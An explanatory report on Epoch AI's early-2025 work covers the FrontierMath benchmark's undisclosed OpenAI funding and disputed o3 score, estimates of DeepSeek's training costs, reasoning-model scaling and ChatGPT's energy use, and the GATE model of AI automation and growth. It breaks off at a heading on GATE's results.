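# Epoch AI from January to June 2025: FrontierMath's funding, the GATE model and Mechanize

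## Epoch AI and OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on artificial intelligence to measure and forecast the field's progress. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered details of hundreds of machine-learning models. Its founders include Jaime Sevilla, its director, and Tamay Besiroglu. Most of its money comes from grants. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy in early 2025, that total about $13 million by the end of 2024 and about $48 million by October 2026. AI companies also pay Epoch for specific projects.

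A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to score and compare AI models. A holdout set is the part they withhold from a developer so they can test its models on problems the developer has not seen. Training builds a model once, and inference is the computing used each time someone runs it. Researchers measure training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computer performs. Developers train reasoning models to work through long chains of steps before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

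### From the launch to the clarification

On 8 November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of hundreds of original problems from across modern mathematics, written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch kept the problems secret, so they should not have been in any model's training data. The best models of the time solved no more than 2% of them. Epoch did not say who had paid for the work.

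On 20 December Epoch posted a fifth version of the FrontierMath paper, which added a line thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". About seven hours later OpenAI announced o3, its newest reasoning model, with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. The timing followed from an agreement Epoch had signed not to reveal the funding before then, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported.

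The line in the paper drew little attention for a month. Then, on 18 January 2025, meemi, a user of the forum LessWrong, posted that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, that many of the people working on it had not known, and that OpenAI was said to have the problems and answers. Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director (he left that spring to co-found the startup Mechanize), apologised in the comments and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and that its promise not to train on them was verbal. When Meyer (2025) covered the affair on 21 January in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, OpenAI had not yet answered his question about whether it had used the problems to train o3.

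Epoch gave the terms in late January in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them. It has the statements and solutions for 250 and would get only the statements for the other 50, the holdout set. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement. Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of GitHub, had paid for a pilot.

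Epoch's statements over those weeks conflict. Besiroglu's apology cited the holdout set as a safeguard and described it as something Epoch already had, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit at about the same time that the team was still developing it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* also quotes his promise that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to the held-back problems and that the test would be "airtight". A few days later Epoch wrote that it was still finalising the set and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements, which made the planned set a weaker safeguard than the one Glazer had described.

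It is unclear who paid for the 50-problem holdout set. In December Besiroglu wrote on Twitter that the set had independent funding, but in January Epoch wrote that OpenAI would own the problems because it had commissioned them. Both can be true only if somebody else paid for part of OpenAI's commission. Epoch's list of funders includes $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for "FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements", but it gives no further description, so it doesn't show whether that money paid for the holdout set.

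The third conflict concerns the contributors. Besiroglu blamed the contract for Epoch's silence towards them, but the clarification conceded that the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling them that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract probably barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's name and the details of its access, but not from saying that it had a corporate sponsor. That would fit with what Besiroglu also said, that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without naming the lab. If so, Epoch, not OpenAI, decided not to tell the other mathematicians about the sponsor.

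### The complaints and the replies

Epoch has more or less conceded that it misled its contributors. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported on X that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly told her they had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access, and most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known. The sponsor's identity mattered because people will often work for a nonprofit at rates they would refuse from a company, and because some contributors worried about AI safety and did not want to help a developer build stronger models. One contributor, however, wrote that hints had made it clear to him that the project had an industry sponsor, with OpenAI the obvious guess, and that he had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it.

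Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, complained in the online discussion Ericson (2025), *Open open benchmarks*, that he had been "tricked" into making a remark for a publicity stunt. He had told *Science* that it would be "game over for mathematicians" if AI got anywhere on FrontierMath, and about six weeks later OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25%. Jason Rute, an AI researcher in the same discussion, thought people were being far too hard on Epoch, but he agreed with Buzzard's complaint. Epoch had made the whole benchmark sound like research mathematics, when about a quarter of its problems were at undergraduate or olympiad level. This matters for interpreting o3's score, because Glazer had written in December that about 40% of the problems he had seen models solve came from the easiest of the three tiers and only 10% from the hardest.

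Besiroglu's assurance about training did not address the worry that OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training on them. Developers improve models largely by making many small changes to the model or its training, scoring each version, and keeping what helps. This requires tests hard enough to tell the versions apart. A company that can run FrontierMath privately, as often as it likes, can score every experimental version on it, which it could not do if an outsider ran the benchmark once, on the finished model. The benchmark would then guide development even if no problem entered the training data, and the final score would be somewhat inflated because the developer chose among versions partly by their FrontierMath scores.

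Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, denied that this had happened. He wrote that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1, "at all". The dates partly support him, because OpenAI scored o3 on a version of the problem set from 26 November 2024, less than four weeks before the announcement. Some commenters also doubted that the access was much use to a company that could easily hire mathematicians to write a private test. But McAleese's denial covers only those two models, and OpenAI kept the problems afterwards. He also called hard, uncontaminated benchmarks incredibly valuable, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep FrontierMath out of its training data and an equally good reason to want a copy that competitors lack.

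The critics are right that, under the contract, Google and Anthropic cannot see the problems unless OpenAI agrees. It is less clear that this has put them at a disadvantage. In October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved one fewer problem than OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the hardest part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

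### Was the o3 score inflated?

Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of AI companies' claims, told Fortune that OpenAI had staged the presentation of o3 to make it look closer to human-level AI than it was. Glazer thought the score was legitimate. He believed OpenAI had not trained on the problems and had no incentive to lie about an internal test, but he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

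The Nobel laureate economist Paul Romer thought this naive. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he called the holdout set an obvious sham because OpenAI would have the statements of the 50 problems and could pay other mathematicians to solve them, or pay the authors for their solutions. He also argued that Glazer was reasoning about incentives like a scholar, for whom exposure as a liar ends a career. In his view, a company in a winner-take-all market needs a false claim to last only until it is ahead, because by the time the truth comes out its customers have nowhere else to go. Romer predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently.

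That prediction was wrong, at least taken literally. On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own test of the released o3. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the model scored about 10%, against the 25% OpenAI had announced. A smaller model, o3-mini, scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible innocent explanations. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its attempts. It may have used more computing power on each answer. It also used 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. The change of problems cannot be the full explanation. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the released o3 had solved those same 45 and none of the new problems, it would still have scored about 16% on the larger set, assuming nearly all the old problems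 carried over.

The amount of computing used per answer probably mattered more. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* relays a comment in which Glazer said the same, explaining that OpenAI had let its models reason for drastically longer than ordinary users can. Epoch's test set a fairly tight limit. The model may run Python code and must submit its answer as a short program, all within a budget of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised that budget tenfold, to a million tokens, because models kept reaching the limit. The early tests of o3 and o3-mini used the old budget.

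The released o3 also differed from the version OpenAI demonstrated in December. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for cost and everyday usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an unrelated reasoning benchmark, also found the released model significantly weaker than the preview.

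None of this proves that OpenAI achieved the December score without training on the answers. But the low April score counts against such training, because a model that had memorised the answers should still have produced them when Epoch tested it, unless OpenAI had trained the released version separately. The more likely fault is that OpenAI announced the score of an unreleased model using a great deal of computing and compared it with the 2% that older models had scored under different conditions.

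A more direct check is to split a model's results by whether OpenAI has the solutions to the problems. Glazer had promised to test o3 on the holdout set, but Epoch does not seem to have published the results. It has published the split for later OpenAI models, in its October 2025 results for GPT-5 Pro, in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In the table, Tiers 1–3 are the original commission and Tier 4 is a later set of exceptionally hard problems.

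| Model | Part of the benchmark | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The Tier 4 rows are stronger evidence because Epoch withholds both the statements and the solutions of the 20 problems, so Romer's objection does not apply. All three models did better on these problems, which OpenAI had never seen. In Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI has the statements, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points worse on the held-back problems. Epoch AI reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant. But with only 53 problems held back in Tiers 1–3, the standard error on that difference is about 8 points, so a real advantage of several points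 could go undetected. The 20 withheld Tier 4 problems may also be easier than the others, which would mask a small advantage on the others. Running the same split on a Google or Anthropic model, which has seen neither group, would show whether they are easier.

The evidence about o3 itself is indirect. OpenAI had the solutions for much longer before it released these later models, and there is still no clear sign that it exploited the solutions.

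### Disclosure, new commissions and the 2026 correction

In its January clarification, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish such arrangements proactively. It has largely kept the second promise. Its results pages disclose OpenAI's funding and exclusive access and link to a conflict-of-interest statement, and its post on GPT-5.4 gives the exact number of problems and solutions OpenAI holds. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model in July 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment and said that it had signed no nondisclosure agreement and would publish the result regardless. However, Epoch's list of funders names its corporate clients but not what they paid, and Epoch may leave out engagements under $30,000.

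Epoch also continued to work for OpenAI. According to the clarification, OpenAI had already commissioned harder problems. These became the 50 problems of Tier 4, which OpenAI also owns because it commissioned them. Thirty mathematicians met for a weekend in May 2025 to finish them. Scientific American reported that participants signed a nondisclosure agreement and discussed the problems only over the messaging app Signal, and that each problem OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve earned its author $7,500. The terms were better this time in one respect, because Epoch kept 20 of the problems entirely to itself, which it had not managed with the first holdout set.

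FrontierMath's largest known flaw, the errors in its problems, was unrelated to OpenAI's access. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a second version, released on 12 June, that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The errors probably survived because the problems were secret and outside mathematicians could not check them.

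All scores rose, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, so errors in the old version had been lowering models' scores. The o3 scores from both OpenAI and Epoch AI come from that old version. The rise is also mild evidence against memorisation, because a model that had learned the old answers would have lost points wherever Epoch corrected one. Epoch lists OpenAI as the client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, without an amount, so OpenAI seems to have paid for corrections to a test on which it competes. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, however.

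## Estimates of DeepSeek's training costs, reasoning models' growth and ChatGPT's energy use

AI companies seldom publish their models' training costs or electricity use, so outsiders have to estimate them from what the companies do disclose, such as a model's size or the price of its output. In early 2025 Epoch's researchers published several such estimates in its weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. According to the newsletter, the posts give their authors' views, which Epoch does not necessarily endorse.

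### How DeepSeek made V3 cheap

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, which it released in December 2024 and said it had trained for about $5.6 million. Many people suspected that DeepSeek was hiding the true cost, but Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch, thought the figure was plausible and explained in two posts how V3's design reduces the computing power it needs.

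Most of the saving in training comes from a design called mixture of experts. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and in an ordinary model every parameter takes part in processing every token. Most of V3's layers instead contain 256 subnetworks, called experts. A router picks eight of them for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Using all of them would have taken about 18 times as much arithmetic.

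Mixture-of-experts models are prone to routing collapse. If the router starts sending more text to a few experts, they get more training, so the router chooses them even more often, until the others are useless. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. V3's router adds an adjustable bonus to each expert's score, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). After every training step, DeepSeek's software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. DeepSeek kept only a very small penalty to guard against extreme imbalances.

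Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the model runs. A language model generates one token at a time, using attention to draw on all the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing them at each step, it stores vectors called keys and values for every earlier token, which take up a lot of memory when the text is long. V3 instead stores one short vector per token in each layer and computes the keys and values from it, which takes extra arithmetic. In Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Erdil estimated that V3 does as much arithmetic for attention as for everything else once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens. Meta's Llama 3 70B reaches that point only at about 50,000.

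Multi-token prediction trains V3 to predict the token after next as well as the next one, so it learns more from each text. During use, the model can also treat the second prediction as a draft and check it at the next step, which nearly doubles its speed, according to the summary of Erdil's architecture post in *1 bookmark for 2025-01-30* (2025).

### Checking the $5.6 million

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported that pre-training (the main stage of training, on ordinary text) took 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower connections. Dividing the total FLOP by the chip time gives about 340 trillion operations per second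 for each chip.

That speed is believable. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI put the rate at 23% of the chip's 8-bit peak. The same speed is about 35% of the lower 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, which is ordinary for a large training run. If DeepSeek had reported far fewer hours than it used, the chips would appear to have run implausibly fast.

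Erdil thought the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much, and he attributed the cost to communication between chips. The experts were on different chips, so each token's data had to travel to eight experts in each of 58 layers. Sending the data out once would move about 10^20 bytes and occupy the cluster's network for more than 11 days, and training requires several such transfers. DeepSeek finished the run in about 55 days by overlapping communication with calculation and by steering tokens towards experts on nearby chips.

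Sceptics also doubted that so little computing could produce such a good model, since Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much and performed worse. Erdil replied that Llama lacked V3's design improvements. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately calculated 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's total of 2.8 million.

These calculations only test whether DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. Anyone can count V3's parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but the token count and GPU-hours are DeepSeek's own figures. If a company understated both in proportion, its figures would still be consistent.

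The $5.6 million also covers only the official training run, which used 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it does not cover salaries. The excluded research may well have cost more than the run. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek was similar, its computing for V3 cost more than $22 million.

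### What R1 added

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 mainly by reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

DeepSeek did not say in January what R1's reinforcement learning had cost. Erdil estimated it by multiplying the number of training steps, the number of answers per step, an average answer length of 4,000 tokens, the model's 37 billion active parameters and eight operations per parameter for each token (four to write the answer and four to learn from it). He got 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as in pre-training. He took the number of answers per step from an earlier DeepSeek paper and said it was his largest source of uncertainty.

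*Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. The paper's supplementary material lists a training cost of $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The table compares Erdil's assumptions with the details in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| | Epoch's estimate | DeepSeek's disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training steps, first phase | about 8,000 | 10,400 |
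| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Cost of the first phase | about $1 million | $202,000 |
| Cost of everything after V3 | about $1 million | $294,000 |

Erdil's total was about three and a half times too high, and it was that close partly by luck. With DeepSeek's real numbers and his assumed answer length, his formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP for the first phase, a hundred times less than he estimated. Yet the phase took about a fifth of the GPU time he expected, so the chips must have run at something like 1% of their peak speed rather than 23%, or somewhat more if the answers were longer. Chips are much less efficient at generating answers token by token than at processing text in bulk, but Erdil had thought that even 5% was unrealistically low. He overestimated both the amount of computation and the chips' efficiency, and these errors offset each other enough to leave his cost estimate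 usable.

The headline of Reuters' *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025) could mislead readers. The $294,000 figure covers only the training that turned V3 into R1. Training both models cost about $5.9 million in total.

### Does cheaper training reduce spending?

Investors took DeepSeek's efficiency as a sign that companies would need less computing and buy fewer chips. Shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell by nearly 17% on 27 January, according to a CNBC report cited in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

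Matthew Barnett, another Epoch researcher, argued the opposite in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less*. He reasoned that better algorithms make large training runs more worthwhile because the same amount of computing produces a better model, and he expected V3's techniques to help even at the largest scales. Better algorithms also make AI cheaper to use. If AI can replace other business inputs, especially labour, customers will increase their purchases by more than the price falls, so total spending will rise.

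Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had reached a similar conclusion from the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a fuel more efficiently can increase total consumption. Barnett thought this was a poor argument, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces consumption, and AI need not behave like a fuel anyway.

He relied instead on the historical record, in which the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year while spending on AI computing had risen more than a thousandfold. This disproves the claim that efficiency must reduce spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, because investors might have spent as much or more with worse algorithms.

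Barnett also gave the best counterexample, which is computers. They became steadily cheaper after 1945, and spending on them grew to about 1% of GDP by 2000. Then the share fell, probably because most people who wanted a computer had one. AI spending would follow the same path if the technology stalled at the level of chatbots, but Barnett expected it to go on to automate work. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so if AI could replace workers at every task, businesses would have reason to spend a hundred times as much on computing.

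Spending so far supports Barnett's view. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Investors in January 2025 were wrong about how much AI companies would spend. It is still unclear whether AI will eventually saturate as computers did.

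### How long could reasoning models scale so fast?

The small cost of R1's reinforcement learning suggested that other developers could increase theirs very quickly. In *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025), Josh You, also of Epoch AI, tried to work out how long such rapid growth could last.

OpenAI had shown a chart on which o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. Josh You concluded that the chart almost certainly counted only reinforcement learning. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used one ten-thousandth as much compute as o3 and still scored about 25% on a difficult mathematics competition, which a model with so little total training could hardly have done.

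Growth at that rate has to end, because reinforcement learning is only one part of a developer's training compute. While that part is small, the developer can multiply it by ten by moving chips over from other work. Once it makes up most of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total, which was then growing about fourfold a year. As a guide to where reasoning models stood, You used Erdil's estimate for R1, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training runs used more than 10^26 FLOP, a gap of a little over two tenfold increases. At three to five months per tenfold increase, reinforcement learning would probably catch up by 2026.

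You's evidence for the starting point was thin. Nvidia and Microsoft had published details of reasoning models that used much less reinforcement learning than he estimated for R1, but those models had also been trained on answers from other companies' models, so they were a poor guide to o1 or o3. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in January that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning and that some were moving quickly to raise their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars.

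According to DeepSeek's later disclosure, R1's reinforcement learning and data preparation took between 5% and 6% of the GPU-hours of V3's pre-training, while Josh You had assumed about 20%. If o1 resembled R1, developers had two or three more months of fast growth left than he thought. Some kept their reinforcement learning at a small scale for longer. MiniMax spent $0.53 million on reinforcement learning for its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), less than twice what DeepSeek spent on R1.

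At least one company caught up sooner than You expected. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had run the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. Growth must have slowed a great deal since, because tenfold every four months is a thousandfold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Developers publish too little about their reinforcement learning for anyone to tell when growth slowed.

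Josh You also suggested, more tentatively, that the models' progress might slow once compute growth did, but allowed that better data or algorithms could keep improving them. There is little sign of a slowdown. In Epoch's tests, GPT-5.4 Pro later scored about five times as high as o3 on FrontierMath, although it had a larger token budget.

### How much energy does a ChatGPT query use?

Josh You's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, published by Epoch AI in February 2025, argued that a typical query to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, used about 0.3 watt-hours. The usual estimate had been about 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search.

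A model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter to write each token. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size. Epoch had estimated 200 billion parameters in total. Josh You doubled this to be cautious and assumed that a quarter were active, which gives 100 billion. He also assumed an answer of 500 tokens, about twice the average in a large dataset of chatbot conversations. The answer then takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion, or 10^14 FLOP.

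An H100 running at full speed would need about a tenth of a second to compute the answer. Josh You assumed that chips answering queries reach 10% of their peak, so the answer takes about one second. An H100 with its share of the server and the data centre can draw 1,500 watts, and he assumed 70% of that in practice, or 1,050 watts. Over one second, that uses 1,050 watt-seconds, or about 0.3 watt-hours.

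You's check on the 10% figure used the prices companies charge for access to Llama 3.1 405B, a model of known size. Many companies sell access to it and compete on price, so their prices should be close to their costs. At full 8-bit speed on chips rented for $2 an hour, a million tokens would cost them 22 cents. They charged $3.50 on average, which implies about 6% of the 8-bit peak. That is equivalent to about 13% of the 16-bit peak used in You's calculation, so 10% was slightly cautious.

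Alex de Vries produced the older figure in 2023 by converting a cost estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis into energy use. SemiAnalysis had assumed older and less efficient chips, a model with 175 billion active parameters and, most importantly, 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output for every query, though few people write questions that long. The comparison with a Google search uses a number Google gave in 2009.

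Some queries use several watt-hours or more. A model has to process its whole input before it answers, and part of that work grows with the square of the input's length. Epoch AI estimated about 2.5 watt-hours for an input of 10,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article, and almost 40 for 100,000 tokens, although OpenAI may have found more efficient methods. Reasoning models also generate more text. On five of You's own questions, o1 and o3-mini produced about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, which would mean roughly 0.75 watt-hours per query if each token used the same energy.

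Two companies later gave figures close to You's estimate. Willison (2025) quotes a June 2025 blog post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the average query at about 0.34 watt-hours. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for its median Gemini text prompt, according to AI Cost Lab's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*. You's estimate suited OpenAI, a client of Epoch's, but the assumptions behind it were public and most of them erred towards higher energy use.

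The companies' figures are weaker confirmation than they look. Altman gave his in an aside in a blog post, as hauntsaninja points out in *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, and did not explain what counts as an average query. Google's median does not show how much energy the heaviest prompts use. Josh You wrote that other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours, and he asked OpenAI and its competitors to publish more. Still, 3 watt-hours now looks far too high for a short text question.

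Epoch's newest figure, from Ostrovsky, is 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot in 2026. This is higher than You's figure, but it also includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. An American household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. AI agents, which read more and work for longer, use substantially more energy per task.

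Critics also object, correctly, that the energy used by one query matters less than AI's total demand. In early 2025 ChatGPT's users were sending a billion messages a day, which at 0.3 watt-hours each required about 12.5 megawatts. By mid-2026 AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, more than a thousand times as much, while the number of ChatGPT users had roughly tripled. Ordinary text chat must therefore be a small part of the total, and a low figure per message is little help in estimating the rest, which includes training, research and agents.

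Joshua You did not dispute this, and cited estimates that AI could use about 10% of American electricity by 2030. Ostrovsky puts the share at a few percent in 2026 and says the power needs of data centres are doubling roughly every year. Chips and software are becoming more efficient, but larger models and additional customers have more than offset the savings, much as Barnett predicted for spending. Some of the harm is local and does not show up in national totals. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines to power a data centre, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

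## GATE, a model of AI automation and economic growth

Matthew Barnett's argument that spending on computing would keep rising assumed that AI would take over work that people do. On 21 March 2025 Epoch published a mathematical model of how that might happen, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase the computing power available for AI. With more computing power, AI can do more of the economy's tasks. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. According to Epoch AI's documentation, Ege Erdil started the project and Tamay Besiroglu coordinated it, with Barnett among the contributors.

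Erdil and Besiroglu had already studied whether AI could cause explosive growth, which researchers usually define as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, ten times the recent average. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), they gave three reasons to expect growth on roughly that scale. First, an AI workforce could expand far faster than a human one. Second, if labour can grow along with everything else, the economy may have increasing returns, so that doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Third, automating many tasks within a few years would by itself produce a burst of output. Erdil and Besiroglu also considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found them inconclusive.

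### The loop in equations

A single planner makes every choice in GATE. Each year it divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI chips, hardware research and software research. It also divides the available computing between training and inference. It aims to maximise an average household's well-being from consumption over the long run, with future consumption discounted by 5% a year. The planner knows in advance exactly how much computing each task will take to automate. The equations have no exact solution, so Epoch's software starts with a guess and improves it step by step.

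The planner is building up effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficient the algorithms have become:

C = Q × S

Q is the hardware stock, measured in operations per year, and S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025. Better algorithms get more out of chips already in use, but better chip designs only benefit chips bought afterwards. About 30% of the hardware wears out each year, and expanding the stock quickly is very expensive.

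Research has diminishing returns. For software, the equation is:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

R is research spending, and θ is a constant that makes the equation match current progress. The default for λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. The term with φ makes each improvement harder to find than the last. Progress also slows toward zero as S approaches a ceiling, by default 10,000 times its 2025 level. Hardware research follows the same equation with different parameter values.

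A developer can make AI more capable by training a bigger model or by letting a smaller one compute for longer on each task. GATE combines the two:

capability = C_T × i^(1/m)

C_T is the effective compute in the largest training run, i is the factor by which inference can increase, and m is the number of tenfold increases in inference that match one tenfold increase in training. If C_T is 10^30 FLOP, i is 100 and m is 2, the system is as capable as one trained on 10^31 FLOP. By default i can reach 100,000, which has the same effect as making the training run about 300 times larger.

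Capability then determines f, the share of tasks AI can do. AI can do every task once capability reaches T. Below T/10^gap, the share stays at its starting value of 10%. In between, it rises with the logarithm of capability:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log capability − log(T/10^gap)) / gap

The default for T is 10^36.5 FLOP, a rough figure that Ajeya Cotra derived in 2020 from comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Epoch considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 plausible. It sets the gap at about 5.9 powers of ten, which is 55% of the distance between T and the largest training run of early 2025 (5 × 10^25 FLOP). Automation therefore starts to rise at around 10^30.6 FLOP, and each tenfold increase after that automates another 15% of tasks. With the full benefit of extra inference, a training run about 230 times as large as the biggest of early 2025 would be enough to start this rise.

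In GATE, "digital workers" run on the computing power left over from AI training. The hardest tasks take 10^24 operations per worker per year, and an Nvidia H100 can perform about 3 × 10^22 in a year. Without better software, replacing one person at such a task would take about 30 of these chips.

The last step turns work into output:

E = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

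Here x is the human and digital labour on a task, E is effective labour, K is capital and Y is output. A is all other technology and stays constant. The default for ρ is −0.65. Because ρ is negative, tasks are complements, so extra work on one adds little to output while the others lag behind. Economists call the resulting drag on growth a Baumol effect.

### What the remaining tasks do to growth

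To see how strong that drag is in a simplified case, suppose AI supplies unlimited labour on a share f of tasks, while capital and human labour stay fixed. When x is infinite and ρ is negative, x^ρ is zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the average and only the remaining share, 1 − f, limits output.

If displaced workers stay idle, E rises by a factor of (1/(1−f))^(1/0.65). Raising that to the power 0.65 gives an output multiple of exactly 1/(1−f). If they move to the remaining tasks instead, each of those tasks gets 1/(1−f) times as many people, and the output multiple becomes (1/(1−f))^1.65. The table also shows the results with ρ at −5, the strongest bottleneck in Epoch's suggested range.

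| Tasks automated | Workers idle, ρ = −0.65 | Workers move, ρ = −0.65 | Workers idle, ρ = −5 | Workers move, ρ = −5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 3.1 | 1.09 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 45 | 1.35 | 6 |

In GATE, the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back output. Even infinite AI labour on half of all tasks only doubles or triples output, and automating the later tasks adds far more than automating the early ones. The results depend just as much on ρ, the parameter that sets how easily one task can substitute for another. With ρ at −5 and no retraining, automating half the economy raises output by only 9%.

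But a bottleneck limits how large the economy can get, and the growth rate depends on how fast the economy reaches that limit. Going from 10% automation to 30% raises output by at most about 50% in this example. If that takes two years, the economy grows 23% a year, and if it takes ten, about 4%. So a forecast of explosive growth well before full automation depends on automation spreading very quickly. At full automation the limit disappears, because the planner can then buy labour as well as capital, and doubling both doubles output.

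### The results

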